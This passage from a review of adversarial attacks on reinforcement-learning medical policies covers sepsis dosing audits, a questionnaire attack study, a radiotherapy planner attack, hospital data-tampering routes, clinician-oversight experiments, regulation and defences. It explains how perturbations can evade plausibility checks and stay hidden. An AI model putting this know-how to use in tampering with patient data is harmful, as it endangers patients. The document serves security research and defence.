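| Lighting attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Compression helped against the two attacks that rely on small changes to individual pixels. It did not help against the lighting attack, probably because it preserves broad changes in brightness. Adversarial training did more harm than good in this test, since the policy then failed seven times out of ten without any attack. Each figure comes from only ten trials, so a difference of one or two successes could be chance, but both defences clearly failed against the lighting attack.

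The main reason for caution is that the attacks assume white-box access to the policy. Jin and colleagues argue that this assumption fits the trend of researchers releasing their policies publicly, though they describe the work as theoretical for now. Their limited test without full access gave mixed results. A lighting attack developed on one policy disrupted another trained on the same task, but a fixed pattern transferred poorly. Attacks developed for the foam task had a limited effect on the needle task. An attacker without the real policy would therefore have the best chance with a substitute trained on the same task.

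## Tests of medical policies with altered numbers

Searches of arXiv and PubMed found no published attack on the live input of a sepsis policy. The searches only partly covered HIV policies, for which the closest known experiment is Lobo and colleagues' poisoning of evaluation records.

The gap is surprising because an attack on a sepsis policy would be easy to test. Researchers can access MIMIC-III, Raghu and colleagues' network is small, and free software libraries contain the standard attacks. Researchers have instead altered the inputs of sepsis policies for other reasons, or attacked RL systems for other medical tasks.

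### A sepsis policy that treats high lactate with less drug

The closest test of sepsis policies is *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, which Ren and Liao presented in November 2026 at the annual symposium of the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA). Doctors usually give more vasopressor as septic shock worsens, but they withdraw it when a dying patient moves to comfort care. Such patients often have very high lactate, and the training records don't label this change of goal. A policy that imitates doctors can therefore learn that high lactate calls for less treatment, which Ren and Liao call "toxic mimicry".

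The audit covered two policies trained on MIMIC-III. Both take 44 inputs from each of the last six four-hour steps and recommend exact doses of fluid and vasopressor, rather than choosing from a grid of dose levels. MedDT imitates the doctors' doses and also receives the patient's earlier treatments. HCT-RL, which does not receive earlier treatments, uses RL to estimate which doses lead to better results and penalizes high value estimates for treatments that are missing from the records.

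In the lactate test, Ren and Liao set a patient's lactate to one fixed value at all six steps, left everything else unchanged and recorded the new doses. They did this with 15 values, from 2 standard deviations below the average to 5 above it. As lactate rose, HCT-RL's average treatment increased steadily, by about 10% in total, while MedDT's fell by about 15% and then rose part of the way back at the highest values.

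The paper's abstract describes MedDT's response as a lower vasopressor dose, but this test measured both drugs together. If f is the fluid dose and v the vasopressor dose, each in the model's own units, the measure is

$$A = \sqrt{f^2 + v^2}$$

Suppose f is 3 and v is 4, so A is 5. A 15% fall takes A to 4.25, which could happen if f dropped to about 1.4 and the vasopressor dose didn't change.

In another test, Ren and Liao measured only the vasopressor dose. They lowered blood pressure in ten steps, first by itself and then while also raising heart rate and lactate. HCT-RL increased the dose more steeply when all three measures worsened. On MIMIC-III, MedDT responded almost identically in both cases. On MIMIC-IV, it recommended less vasopressor when all three measures worsened than when only blood pressure fell. This is better evidence of a dangerous vasopressor rule, although it doesn't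 separate the effect of lactate from that of heart rate.

MedDT would have scored better than HCT-RL on the usual evaluation. Its doses were much closer to the doctors' (a mean squared error of 0.0098, against 0.0742), and its estimated value from off-policy evaluation was slightly higher (65.3, against 63.4).

Ren and Liao blame MedDT's use of earlier treatments, which they think let it copy doctors without learning from the patient's condition. That is plausible, but the two policies also differ in how they learn and in whether they estimate values, so comparing them can't show which difference is responsible. Leaving out past treatments can also be dangerous, since Lu and colleagues' policies gave far too much of both drugs without them.

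The "correct" answer in the lactate test is also debatable. Under guidelines, clinicians adjust vasopressors mainly to reach a blood pressure target, so a high lactate with an unchanged pressure doesn't clearly justify a higher dose. Ren and Liao acknowledge that changing one measurement independently of the others is a simplification.

The lactate and blood pressure results come from one training run out of five, and Lu and colleagues showed how much a new random seed can change the doses. In a third test, which added random noise to creatinine (a blood measure of kidney function), MedDT's sensitivity to the noise rose from 0.058 on MIMIC-III to 0.10 on MIMIC-IV in a single run. Ren and Liao present this as a sign that the policy becomes less reliable on new data, but the average over all five runs rose only from 0.060 to 0.062, so the evidence that MedDT got worse is weak. HCT-RL was less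 sensitive than MedDT on both databases.

### How the audit differs from an attack

Ren and Liao chose their changes in advance, applied the same ones to every patient and averaged the results. An attacker would search for the change that most affects one patient's dose, within a limit on how much can be altered. A policy could pass the audit because its average response is sensible and still give a dangerous dose to a patient whose record had been altered this way.

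The changes also differ in size. The lactate test covers a range of seven standard deviations, far more than a small perturbation. The creatinine noise was smaller, with a standard deviation of 0.5, but it was random and affected only six numbers, one for each time step. If every number in the record had the same effect on the dose, an attacker who moved all 264 (44 inputs at six steps) by 0.5 standard deviations, each in the most harmful direction, would change the dose more than 100 times as much as the creatinine noise typically does.

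The audit could still help an attacker decide whether to raise or lower a value. Someone who wanted MedDT to undertreat a patient might raise the lactate, even though this makes the patient look sicker. Staff who checked only for suspiciously healthy values would miss the change. But the average effect was modest even when all six lactate values were false.

Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, altered inputs to find which ones a sepsis policy depends on. The policy ran in ICU-Sepsis, a simulator built from the records of about 17,000 MIMIC-III patients. In one test, Gross removed each of the 47 inputs in turn, and in another, shuffled each input's values between patient states. The fluid dose from the previous four hours was the most important input in 93.4% of states. A false treatment entry might therefore change the decisions of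 a policy like this more than a false blood pressure would.

But removing or shuffling an input is a crude change. The policy also receives only 716 different sets of clinical values, one for each cluster of similar patients, so the test doesn't show how the policy would respond to values slightly different from these.

Gross also calculated that survival in the simulator ranges from 63.3% under the worst possible policy to 87.5% under the best. Even an attacker who controlled every dose could therefore lower survival by at most about 24 percentage points. The limit may be higher for real patients, because the simulator's probabilities come from treatments that doctors chose, and doctors rarely choose a treatment they expect to be very harmful.

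### Six attacks on a medical questionnaire

*Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (Liu, 2025) uses optimised attacks on medical numbers. The system asks a person up to eight questions and then predicts whether their risk of dying within four years is high or low. A deep Q-network chooses the questions, and a second network, the guesser, makes the prediction. The data are 182,630 records from an American household health survey, two-thirds of which were used for training.

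Liu tested six white-box attacks on the data of 1,000 people whose risk the system had predicted correctly. Each attack was run with seven perturbation budgets, from 0.1 to 2.0, on a scale where every answer lies between −1 and 1. The average success rate ranged from 33.08% for FGSM to 64.70% for AutoAttack.

| Attack | How it works | Lowest success | Average success | Highest success | Seconds per attack |
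|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Takes one step using the gradient | 18% | 33% | 57% | 0.06 |
| BIM | Repeats FGSM in small steps | 22% | 40% | 67% | 0.3 |
| PGD | Takes small steps and projects back into the budget | 23% | 45% | 72% | 0.9 |
| DeepFool | Looks for the nearest input with a different prediction | 28% | 49% | 79% | 2.8 |
| C&W | Balances a small change against a successful one | 28% | 54% | 85% | 18 |
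| AutoAttack | Combines several attacks | 37% | 65% | 91% | 47 |

Attacks succeeded more often with larger budgets, so the averages depend heavily on which budgets Liu included. A budget of 0.1 allows an attack to change a person's age by about three years or body mass index (BMI) by 1.5 points. A budget of 2.0 allows it to change any answer to any other. Liu accepts that a clinician could easily spot changes as large as turning a 20-year-old into a 60-year-old. The lowest figures, 18% to 37%, are therefore the most relevant to a subtle attack, and they are still serious failure rates.

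### Projection onto plausible values

Liu also wanted the altered records to make medical sense, and wrote 247 rules for them. Some set limits on single values, and others link values together, such as a rule that only women between 15 and 50 can be pregnant. When an altered record x′ breaks a rule, the software moves the offending value to the nearest permitted one. It then checks the other rules again, because the correction may have broken one of them. If this gets stuck, it looks for the closest record that obeys every rule:

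$$x'' = \arg\min_{z \in C} \lVert z - x' \rVert_2$$

where C is the set of all records that obey the rules.

Projection would remove only part of an attack on the record of the man with pneumonia. Suppose his systolic pressure is 82 mm Hg and his diastolic 46. Mean arterial pressure is usually about a third of the way from diastolic to systolic, so his is about 58. An attacker changes only the mean, to 68, and a rule requires it to be within 5 mm Hg of the estimate. Projection replaces the altered record with the closest one that obeys the rule, which has a mean of about 65, a systolic pressure of 83 and a diastolic of 48. The mean is still almost 7 mm Hg too high, enough to make the man appear to be roughly at his treatment target. An attacker who raised all three pressures by 10 mm Hg wouldn't break the rule.

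One of Liu's examples has a similar weakness. An attack changes a 25-year-old's BMI from 35 to 18, and the software corrects it to 22.5. For someone 1.75 metres tall, that is still a drop from about 107 kg to 69 kg. The new record is plausible by itself, but anyone who has met the patient or seen the old record would find it implausible.

The rules may also have restricted the attacks less than their number suggests. Several example rules concern glucose or blood pressure, but neither is among the system's 50 inputs. Most inputs are answers to survey questions, such as whether a doctor has ever diagnosed cancer. If "no" is −1 and "yes" is 1, an attack with a budget of 0.1 can produce −0.9, which matches neither answer. None of the five categories of rule clearly prevents this. Some of the attacks' success at small budgets may therefore depend on impossible answers.

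Liu reports a 97.6% success rate for generating plausible records, but this is the share of experimental configurations that succeeded, not of people. Of the 42 combinations of attack and budget, 41 passed the first check on single values, 35 kept the expected correlations, and 40 obeyed all the rules after automatic correction. No clinician judged the records.

### What the questionnaire attacks changed

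The attacks aimed to change the guesser's risk prediction, so they are closer to attacks on an ordinary classifier than on a treatment policy, although an RL policy chooses the questions. A successful attack put someone in the wrong risk group but did not choose a drug or dose.

Most of the successes were probably false alarms. Only 4.5% of people in the survey died within four years, so if Liu chose the 1,000 correct predictions at random, at least 95% of them should be for people at low risk. Changing a prediction from "low" to "high" could lead to unnecessary tests, but it is less dangerous than hiding a real risk. The overall success rates are little help in estimating how often the attacks hid a real risk.

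Liu suggests that models using tables of numbers are more vulnerable than image models, citing success rates of 15% to 25% for attacks on medical images. This comparison looks wrong because the white-box attacks by Finlayson and colleagues reduced the accuracy of their image classifiers to zero.

### Attacks on a radiotherapy planner

The third system makes decisions that affect treatment more directly. *Actor Critic with Experience Replay-based automatic treatment planning for prostate cancer* (Abrar et al., 2025) describes an RL policy that adjusts the settings of beam-design software for radiotherapy. Planners otherwise adjust these settings themselves, repeatedly, until the plan gives the prostate enough radiation and sufficiently spares the bladder and rectum. At each step, the policy raises or lowers one of nine settings, so it has 18 possible actions.

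The policy takes 300 numbers as input, 100 for each organ. Each set of 100 traces a dose-volume histogram, a curve that shows how much of the organ receives at least a given dose. In tests without an attack, the policy raised the average plan score from 6.20 to 8.93 out of 9.

Abrar and colleagues attacked both this policy, which uses an algorithm called ACER, and a deep Q-network (DQN) planner that some of them had built earlier. They used white-box FGSM on 30 treatment plans at each of three perturbation budgets. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

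| Budget | New planner (ACER) | Earlier planner (DQN) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0% | 30% |
| 0.01 | 3.3% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 53.3% | 93.3% |

If the curves run from 0 to 1, the smallest budget changes each point by a tenth of a percentage point of the organ's volume, which is too small to see on a graph. In one example, this change made the DQN planner choose a different setting, and the plan's score fell from 3 to 2.26 instead of rising to 4. The ACER planner kept its choice for the same patient and raised the score to 5.

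Abrar and colleagues partly attribute the difference to the gap between the two best actions. In the ACER planner, the probabilities of these actions differed by an average of 67 percentage points. In the DQN planner, the two highest Q-values differed by about 7%, and the smallest attack lowered the top one by an average of 19%. The two gaps aren't directly comparable, because probabilities and Q-values are on different scales. The attack also left the DQN planner's action unchanged in most cases, even though the average drop exceeded the average gap, presumably because it lowered the other Q-values too.

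They also point out that several adjustments can improve the same plan. This helps explain why the ACER planner did well, and it means a changed action may do little harm. The test measured only the effect on the next plan, but the planner can make up to 20 adjustments and might correct a bad one later.

The attacks apparently had no rules to keep the altered numbers plausible. A genuine curve never rises, because the share of an organ that receives at least a given dose cannot increase with the dose. FGSM can raise one point by 0.1 and lower the one before it by 0.1, which would leave visible bumps in a flat part of the curve. A simple check for rises could reject many of the attacks at the largest budget, but probably fewer at 0.001.

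### Why a failed attack doesn't prove robustness

The ACER planner's 0% success rate at the smallest budget is encouraging, but the sample of 30 plans is small. If the true rate were 10%, a test of that many plans would still produce no successes about 4% of the time.

A larger problem is that FGSM may have missed changes that would have worked, as it did in the DQN tests. When the budget grew from 0.01 to 0.1, FGSM's success fell from 30 plans out of 30 to 28. Every change allowed at 0.01 is also allowed at 0.1, so a harmful change still existed for each of the other two plans, but FGSM took too large a step to find it.

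Gradients can also vanish, as they did for Huang and colleagues' deep Q-networks in Atari games. Abrar and colleagues warn that the DQN planner has the same problem, which they too solved by converting the Q-values to probabilities. Without that step, the attack would probably have failed, and the planner would have looked robust even though FGSM can mislead it every time at a budget of 0.01.

Using probabilities doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose a policy has two actions, and the preferred one leads by z in raw score. Its probability is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and if the attack's loss is −log p, the slope of that loss with respect to z has size 1 − p. The slope is about 0.12 when the lead is 2, but only about 0.000000002 when the lead is 20, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can round to zero. FGSM then leaves the input unchanged because it has no slope to follow. But if each of 300 inputs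 could lower the lead by 0.1 within the budget, changing them all would lower it by 30 and reverse the decision. An attacker could find this change from the raw scores.

The ACER planner's average gap of 67 points suggests that most of its probabilities weren't this extreme, so vanishing gradients may not explain its results. But Abrar and colleagues say FGSM may be too weak against the planner, and they plan to use stronger attacks.

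A weak attack can make a policy look more robust than it is. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) compares several attacks on a policy for a simulated hopping robot, trained to resist altered inputs. The policy scored 3,705 without an attack and 3,789 under one called "critic", so it seemed unaffected. Random changes to the inputs lowered the score to 2,710. An attacker trained by RL to do as much damage as possible lowered it to 1,076, with the same limit on how much it could change the inputs.

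### Comparing the four medical studies

Only Liu combined a deliberate attack with plausibility rules, and only Abrar and colleagues attacked a policy whose actions shape a treatment. Neither studied sepsis or HIV. The two sepsis studies altered inputs without searching for the most harmful change.

| Study | Access used | Size of change | Plausibility limits | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
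| Ren and Liao, sepsis | Inputs and recommended doses | Lactate across seven standard deviations; smaller random noise in creatinine | None between measurements | Average change in dose |
| Gross, sepsis simulator | Inputs and the network's weights | One whole input removed or shuffled | None | Simulated survival and choice of treatment |
| Liu, questionnaire | White-box | 0.1 to 2.0 on a scale from −1 to 1 | 247 rules, with automatic correction | Changed prediction of death within four years |
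| Abrar and colleagues, radiotherapy | White-box | 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 per point on the curve | None described | Changed adjustment and score of the next plan |

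## Who could alter the data, and whether clinicians would notice

All the attacks described so far require someone to change the data before the policy receives them. Hospital data pass through several machines on the way, and which one the attacker chooses affects what clinicians see as well as what the policy receives.

### From the bedside to the policy

A blood pressure reading usually comes from a bedside monitor, which sends it over the hospital's network to the patient's electronic record. Software then copies it from the record, combines it with other readings and passes the result to the policy. Laboratory results travel through the laboratory's own computer system, and scans travel through an image archive. Someone with enough access could change the data on any of these machines or on the connections between them.

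Suppose an attacker raises the recorded mean arterial pressure of the man with pneumonia from 58 to 68 mm Hg. The policy receives 68 in every row of this table, but the clinician doesn't always see 68.

| Where the reading changes | What the clinician sees | What could reveal the change |
|---|---|---|
| In the bedside monitor | 68 on the monitor and in the chart | Measuring again with other equipment, or examining the patient |
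| Between the monitor and the record | 58 on the monitor, 68 in the chart | Comparing the chart with the monitor |
| In the copy prepared for the policy | 58 on the monitor and in the chart | Advice that doesn't fit the chart |

A change inside the monitor is the hardest to find afterwards, because all the records agree. But the policy matters least here, since a doctor who believes the false reading of 68 might withhold norepinephrine without any computer advice. An attack on the policy's copy of the data can affect treatment only through the policy's advice, and clinicians still have the correct numbers.

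A nurse can enter a false value by hand, but normally under their own login and for one patient at a time. A database administrator or software supplier might be able to change the copy of the data that the policy reads for every patient in the hospital. An outsider would first have to break into the system.

### The Contec warnings

Tampering with patient data at the source is a realistic concern. In *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025), CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, reported a hidden way into a bedside monitor, present in every firmware version it analysed. The agency warned that an outsider might be able to run code on the device and change its settings, and that staff could then respond wrongly to the vital signs on the screen. A hospital might not know that it owns one of these monitors, because resellers may sell them under other names.

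CISA's technical advisory, *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor (Update A)*, rates the flaws 9.3 out of 10 for severity. It also says an attacker could target all the vulnerable monitors on a shared network at once.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, also issued a warning, *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed*. The FDA told users that no software patch was available at the time and advised them to look for differences between the vital signs on the screen and the patient's actual condition. This is sound advice for any monitor, and the comparison is the only check in the table that still works when all the records match.

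The FDA knew of no incidents, injuries or deaths related to these flaws when it announced the warning. The warnings show that someone could take control of such a monitor, but not that anyone has used one to display false readings.

Mirsky and colleagues added and removed lung cancers in CT images. They also intercepted and altered scans on a working hospital network, in a test the hospital had approved.

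Criminal attacks on hospitals have usually been much cruder. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), guidance for manufacturers, mentions the WannaCry ransomware, which affected hospitals and medical devices around the world, and a 2020 ransomware attack that forced a German hospital to divert patients. Staff notice ransomware at once because it makes computers unusable. None of these warnings or examples describes an attacker who quietly changed patient data to mislead a treatment policy. Sepsis policies have barely reached live hospital systems, so there has been little opportunity for such an attack, and a small change to a reading could easily pass for an ordinary error.

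### What a subtle attack adds

Anyone who can rewrite a patient's record could probably harm the patient more easily with a simple change, such as deleting a drug allergy or altering a prescribed dose, than by attacking a reinforcement learning policy. An attacker would have reason to target the policy only if doing so offered something that these simpler methods don't.

Altering a patient's data might let someone affect treatment without the authority to prescribe. Hospital software normally allows only certain staff to order norepinephrine, and a pharmacist or nurse may check the order. A technician who can edit vital signs but not prescriptions could change the policy's advice and cause a doctor to write the wrong order. But false vital signs can also mislead a doctor directly, so the policy adds a new risk only when a change is too small to affect the doctor's own judgement but large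 enough to change the policy's advice.

Altering a patient's data might be easier to hide than altering a prescription. A prescription carries the name of the person who ordered it, whereas a blood pressure reading that is wrong by 1 mm Hg looks like normal variation. But changes this small mostly make the model switch between treatments it scores almost equally, so an attack that stays hidden usually does less harm to each patient.

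I think scale is the strongest of these reasons, because one change to a shared data feed could affect every patient whose data pass through it.

Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients with sepsis in a year, and 160 of them would normally die. An attack changes the policy's advice for 250 patients, doctors follow the false advice for half of those, and each wrong treatment lowers the chance of survival by 4 percentage points. About five more patients would die. Chance alone typically moves the yearly total by about 12, so the hospital's death rate wouldn't reveal the attack.

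### Who would want to do this

Few attackers would have a use for harm spread so thinly across patients. Someone who wants to kill a particular patient needs a larger and more certain effect. A criminal who wants a ransom has to announce the attack and might not need to alter any data. If a hospital can't prove that its records are intact, a believable threat alone could make staff recheck them all.

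Money is a more ordinary motive. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of a doctor who alters an image to get surgery approved. An attacker would have no such obvious way to profit from changing a sepsis dose.

Fraud committed for other reasons could still distort a sepsis policy's advice. American hospitals report how often they give septic patients the recommended early treatment, under a quality measure called SEP-1. A staff member who wanted to improve the hospital's results might record fluid that a patient never received. A policy that uses past treatments as input would then give advice as if the patient had received it. Gross's simulator test suggests that such an entry could change what the policy recommends.

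A company that sells a policy would gain more by altering the records used to evaluate it, the kind of attack Lobo and colleagues tested. One false evaluation could influence every hospital considering the product.

### How often doctors stop dangerous advice

If someone alters the data, the clinician is the last check before the patient receives the drug. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested this check with 38 intensive care doctors at Imperial College London. Each doctor visited six simulated patients in a mock ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. The doctors chose hourly doses of fluid and noradrenaline (norepinephrine), saw a recommendation from what they believed was an AI system, and then chose again. They also said whether they would stop the recommendation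 if a machine were about to carry it out.

The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves. Each doctor saw four safe ones and two unsafe ones, which called for far too much or too little of a drug. The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. For 92% of the unsafe ones, they either stopped the recommendation or asked for a senior colleague's opinion, which left about 6 of the 76 unquestioned.

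In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse tried up to three times, following a script, to change the doctor's mind. This rarely worked, but it did persuade two junior doctors to accept unsafe advice they had rejected.

These are good results for large errors, but doctors on a real ward may do worse, because those in the study had no time pressure and no other patients. Festor and colleagues also acknowledge that their cautious definition of "unsafe" could have made the advice easier to reject.

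Because doctors also rejected 29% of safe recommendations, a rejection is weak evidence that someone has tampered with the data. Suppose that 10 recommendations in 1,000 are unsafe. At these rates, doctors would reject about 8 of them, along with 287 safe ones. If a hospital investigated every rejection, about 97% of the recommendations it checked would be safe.

### Advice that is wrong but not extreme

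A small perturbation is more likely to produce a questionable dose than an absurd one, and doctors seem worse at resisting questionable doses. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* describes an online experiment in which 228 American critical care physicians chose treatments for difficult cases based on real patients. Five sepsis experts had rated every option in advance. The AI system was real but performed poorly on these cases. Physicians who always followed its single recommendation would have chosen a top-rated treatment only 31.8% of the time.

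Physicians who saw that poor recommendation chose a top-rated treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for physicians without advice, but the difference was not statistically significant. Those who saw it often adjusted it to a neighbouring treatment, which tended to be much better than their other choices. This suggests that a clinician can partly repair bad advice.

The advice still influenced the physicians, who chose the exact treatment it recommended in 26.8% of decisions, up from 8.0% without advice. The increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. An attacker who changed a recommendation to a plausible but worse treatment could therefore expect some physicians to follow it.

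Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, measured how much AI advice changes the doses doctors prescribe. They gave 86 intensive care doctors 16 cases each on a computer, some with suggestions from the AI Clinician. The suggestions shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 mL an hour (360 mL over a four-hour step) and the vasopressor dose by 0.05 µg/kg/min. Adding an explanation of which measurements had influenced the AI made almost no difference.

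AI advice can also change treatment when clinicians don't follow it. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023), 24 intensive care clinicians thought aloud while treating four patients, three of them with advice from a version of the AI Clinician. The researchers chose cases where the AI disagreed with what doctors had usually done. With advice, clinicians made the same choice as the AI 42% of the time, up from 33% without it, and their agreement with the senior doctors' usual choice fell from 63% to 50%. When clinicians with advice departed from that usual choice, only 6 of their 36 decisions fully matched the AI's advice.

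The clinicians' comments help explain this. Seven always ignored the advice, two always accepted at least part of it, and three either accepted or rejected it as a whole. The other twelve negotiated, for example by accepting the fluid but not the vasopressor, or by waiting to see whether the fluid worked. The percentages are rough because there were only 24 participants. A test that counted only how many clinicians followed a false recommendation could miss some of its effect.

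### Why a wrong input is harder to notice

In all of these experiments, the patient data were correct and only the quality of the advice varied. The results are therefore a reasonable guide to how well clinicians would do if an attack altered the policy's copy of the data but left the chart accurate. They can't show how well clinicians would do if the chart were also false.

A doctor can check a recommended dose against the chart. In a study by Sivaraman and colleagues, one participant saw that a patient's blood pressure wasn't low and asked, "why in the world is the AI asking me to start pressors?" If an attacker had lowered the blood pressure recorded in the chart, the same advice would have looked sensible. To notice a false input, the doctor has to compare the chart with something outside it, usually the patient.

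Eleven of the 24 clinicians said a useful next step would be to collect more information at the bedside, for example by raising the patient's legs to see whether the circulation improves, or by using ultrasound. These checks are much harder for an attacker to defeat than another look at the record, because their results don't come from the record. Bedside checks work better for some inputs than others. A nurse can repeat a blood pressure measurement in a minute, but nobody can tell a lactate level or an HIV viral load by looking at the patient.

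Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, analysed where 19 of the doctors in the simulated ward looked. The doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) against 704 for safe advice. Nearly all the extra attention went to the recommendation, so unsafe advice may not prompt doctors to look more closely at the explanations beside it, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest difference.

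Festor and colleagues found that unsafe advice didn't make the doctors look significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin. The doctors had already assessed the patient, so they may have had enough information to reject the advice without looking again. But this means they were relying on their first assessment, and if false readings had shaped it, a conflict with the AI might not have led them to discover the error.

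### Disagreement about the right dose

Doctors often disagree about how to treat sepsis, so a wrong dose could go unnoticed. In the 228-physician experiment, the physicians who received no advice chose between them an average of 7.7 different treatments per difficult case, from the 14 to 16 available. The experts rated at least three treatments per patient as likely to help.

The doctors in the eye-tracking study also varied widely in the fluid doses they chose before seeing any advice, differing from the group's average by a mean of 217 mL an hour. An attack that moved a recommendation by 100 mL an hour would leave it well within the range a colleague might order.

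This disagreement also makes false inputs harder to detect. A doctor who gets surprising advice can attribute it to a different treatment style instead of asking whether the data are right. Two of Sivaraman and colleagues' participants already thought that many clinicians give too much fluid, so they could already explain advice to give more fluid without questioning the data.

A patient's later condition might not expose a false recommendation. In *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) trained models on the records of 33,779 patients to predict how the severity of their illness would change over the next 6 to 18 hours. The predictions were almost as accurate when they shuffled the treatment doses at random. The models may have failed to learn what the treatments do. But if doses within the usual range have effects too small to measure against everything else happening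 to a patient, a hospital would struggle to trace a bad outcome to a false recommendation.

### What regulators require

Since March 2023, American law has set cybersecurity requirements for new medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A manufacturer that applies to sell one must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after the sale. It must also provide updates, list the device's software components and maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure.

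The FDA's 2026 guidance explains how manufacturers can meet these duties. Its recommendations aren't binding, but they apply to devices that contain AI. According to the guidance, manufacturers should consider the whole system around a device. In its example, a thermometer poses little cybersecurity risk by itself but much more if it is part of a safety-critical control loop. By the same reasoning, a blood pressure monitor needs more protection if a treatment policy uses its readings.

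The guidance recommends checking that data come from a trusted source and weren't altered in transit. It warns manufacturers not to rely on ordinary error-detecting codes for this, because those codes catch accidental noise but don't protect against a deliberate attacker. It also recommends checking that values fall within safe limits and keeping logs that investigators can use after an attack.

These measures would make it harder to change a reading between the monitor and the policy. But according to the guidance, cryptographic checks confirm that data are unaltered, not that they are valid. An attacker who controls the monitor could make it send a false 68 that passes every check on its origin and a range check too.

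The law also applies only when a manufacturer submits a device for authorisation, so monitors that hospitals bought before 2023 may not meet its requirements. Hospitals can keep using such equipment for years.

The FDA has been slower to finalize its guidance on AI. Its January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, covers the design, testing and monitoring of medical AI, and includes data poisoning and deliberately altered inputs among the threats to consider. In early 2026, the final version was still on the FDA's "B-list" of planned guidance, which has lower priority than its A-list.

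The European Union's AI Act deals with these attacks more directly. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, their developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model fail. The article doesn't specify how large a change in the data a system must withstand or how well it must perform, so a developer could reach very different conclusions about whether a policy complies depending on whether they test it against changes of 1 mm Hg or 10 mm Hg.

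These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. A sepsis policy sold as a medical device would probably fall under the later date, which is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

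## Training and checking policies to resist altered inputs

A hospital can check data before a policy uses them, and it can limit the doses the policy may recommend. Developers can also train the policy to tolerate false values. Researchers have tested most of these defences on video games and simulated robots, so their value for sepsis or HIV care is largely inferred.

### Why small changes pass simple limits

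The simplest input check rejects impossible values. Liu's 247 rules for the medical questionnaire also rejected implausible combinations of values. Such checks work best against attacks that set a few inputs to extreme values, as Qu and colleagues' attack did.

A hospital could also limit how much a value may change between consecutive measurements, but the limit has to allow for ordinary variation. One example is prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood marker that doctors use to follow prostate cancer. According to *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two consecutive PSA results have to differ by about 19% before anyone can tell a real change from normal variation in the patient and the laboratory. A 19% limit would accept a false result that is 15% too low, and a much stricter limit would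 reject many genuine results.

The same applies to the man with pneumonia. Suppose repeated readings of his blood pressure have a standard deviation of 3 mm Hg. The difference between two readings then has a standard deviation of about 4.2 mm Hg, so a check that wrongly flags only 5% of pairs of unaltered readings needs a limit of about 8 mm Hg. In the earlier three-input example, the attacker had to change the pressure by only 0.9 mm Hg, well below that limit.

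A defense that compares independent measurements is harder to defeat. If the policy uses the average of two devices and the attacker controls one, the attacker has to alter that device's reading by twice as much to have the same effect. The median of three devices is safer still. With true readings of 57, 58 and 60 mm Hg, an attacker who changes the 57 to 100 moves the median only from 58 to 60. But the devices must send their data by separate routes, because someone who can edit the shared record can change all three readings. Few patients have three blood pressure devices, and a second lactate or HIV viral load result requires another test. None of the sepsis or HIV studies described so far tested this kind of comparison against an attacker.

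### Detecting and repairing false observations

A learned detector can look for patterns that fixed limits miss. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) adds two neural networks in front of an existing policy without changing it. The first, the detector, learns to reconstruct normal sequences of observations. If any value in the latest observation differs too much from its reconstruction, the second, the denoiser, replaces the observation with an estimate of the true one.

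The team trained the denoiser by altering stored observations and teaching it to recover the originals. This method would suit a hospital because nobody has to attack a policy while it is treating patients.

On simulated robots, the defended policies kept between 91% and 100% of their ordinary reward. One attack cut a running robot's reward to 1,770, and the defence restored it to 8,946, about the same as without an attack. The defence did much worse for one policy controlling a four-legged robot, where the reward fell from 5,538 without an attack to 1,042 under the most damaging attack.

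Those attackers didn't know about the defence. When Xiong and colleagues let the attacker target the detector and denoiser as well, the defended reward fell by up to another 28%. In other tests it rose, once by 40%. An attacker who knows more could always reuse the original attack, so a rise means that the new attack was poorly optimised. A well-designed attack could therefore probably reduce the reward by more than 28%.

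Detecting altered inputs would be harder in intensive care, where a sudden change may be the first sign of an emergency. If a patient's blood pressure does fall from 70 to 45 mm Hg, a denoiser trained mostly on stable patients might replace the 45 with a value closer to 70. Alerting a nurse to the suspicious reading would be safer than correcting it automatically.

False alarms would also accumulate over a patient's stay. The least accurate detector in the study, which did not include medical data, wrongly flagged 5% of normal observations as altered. At that rate, about half of all patients would have at least one false alarm over a typical stay of 14 time steps, if the errors were independent.

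### Training against the worst observation

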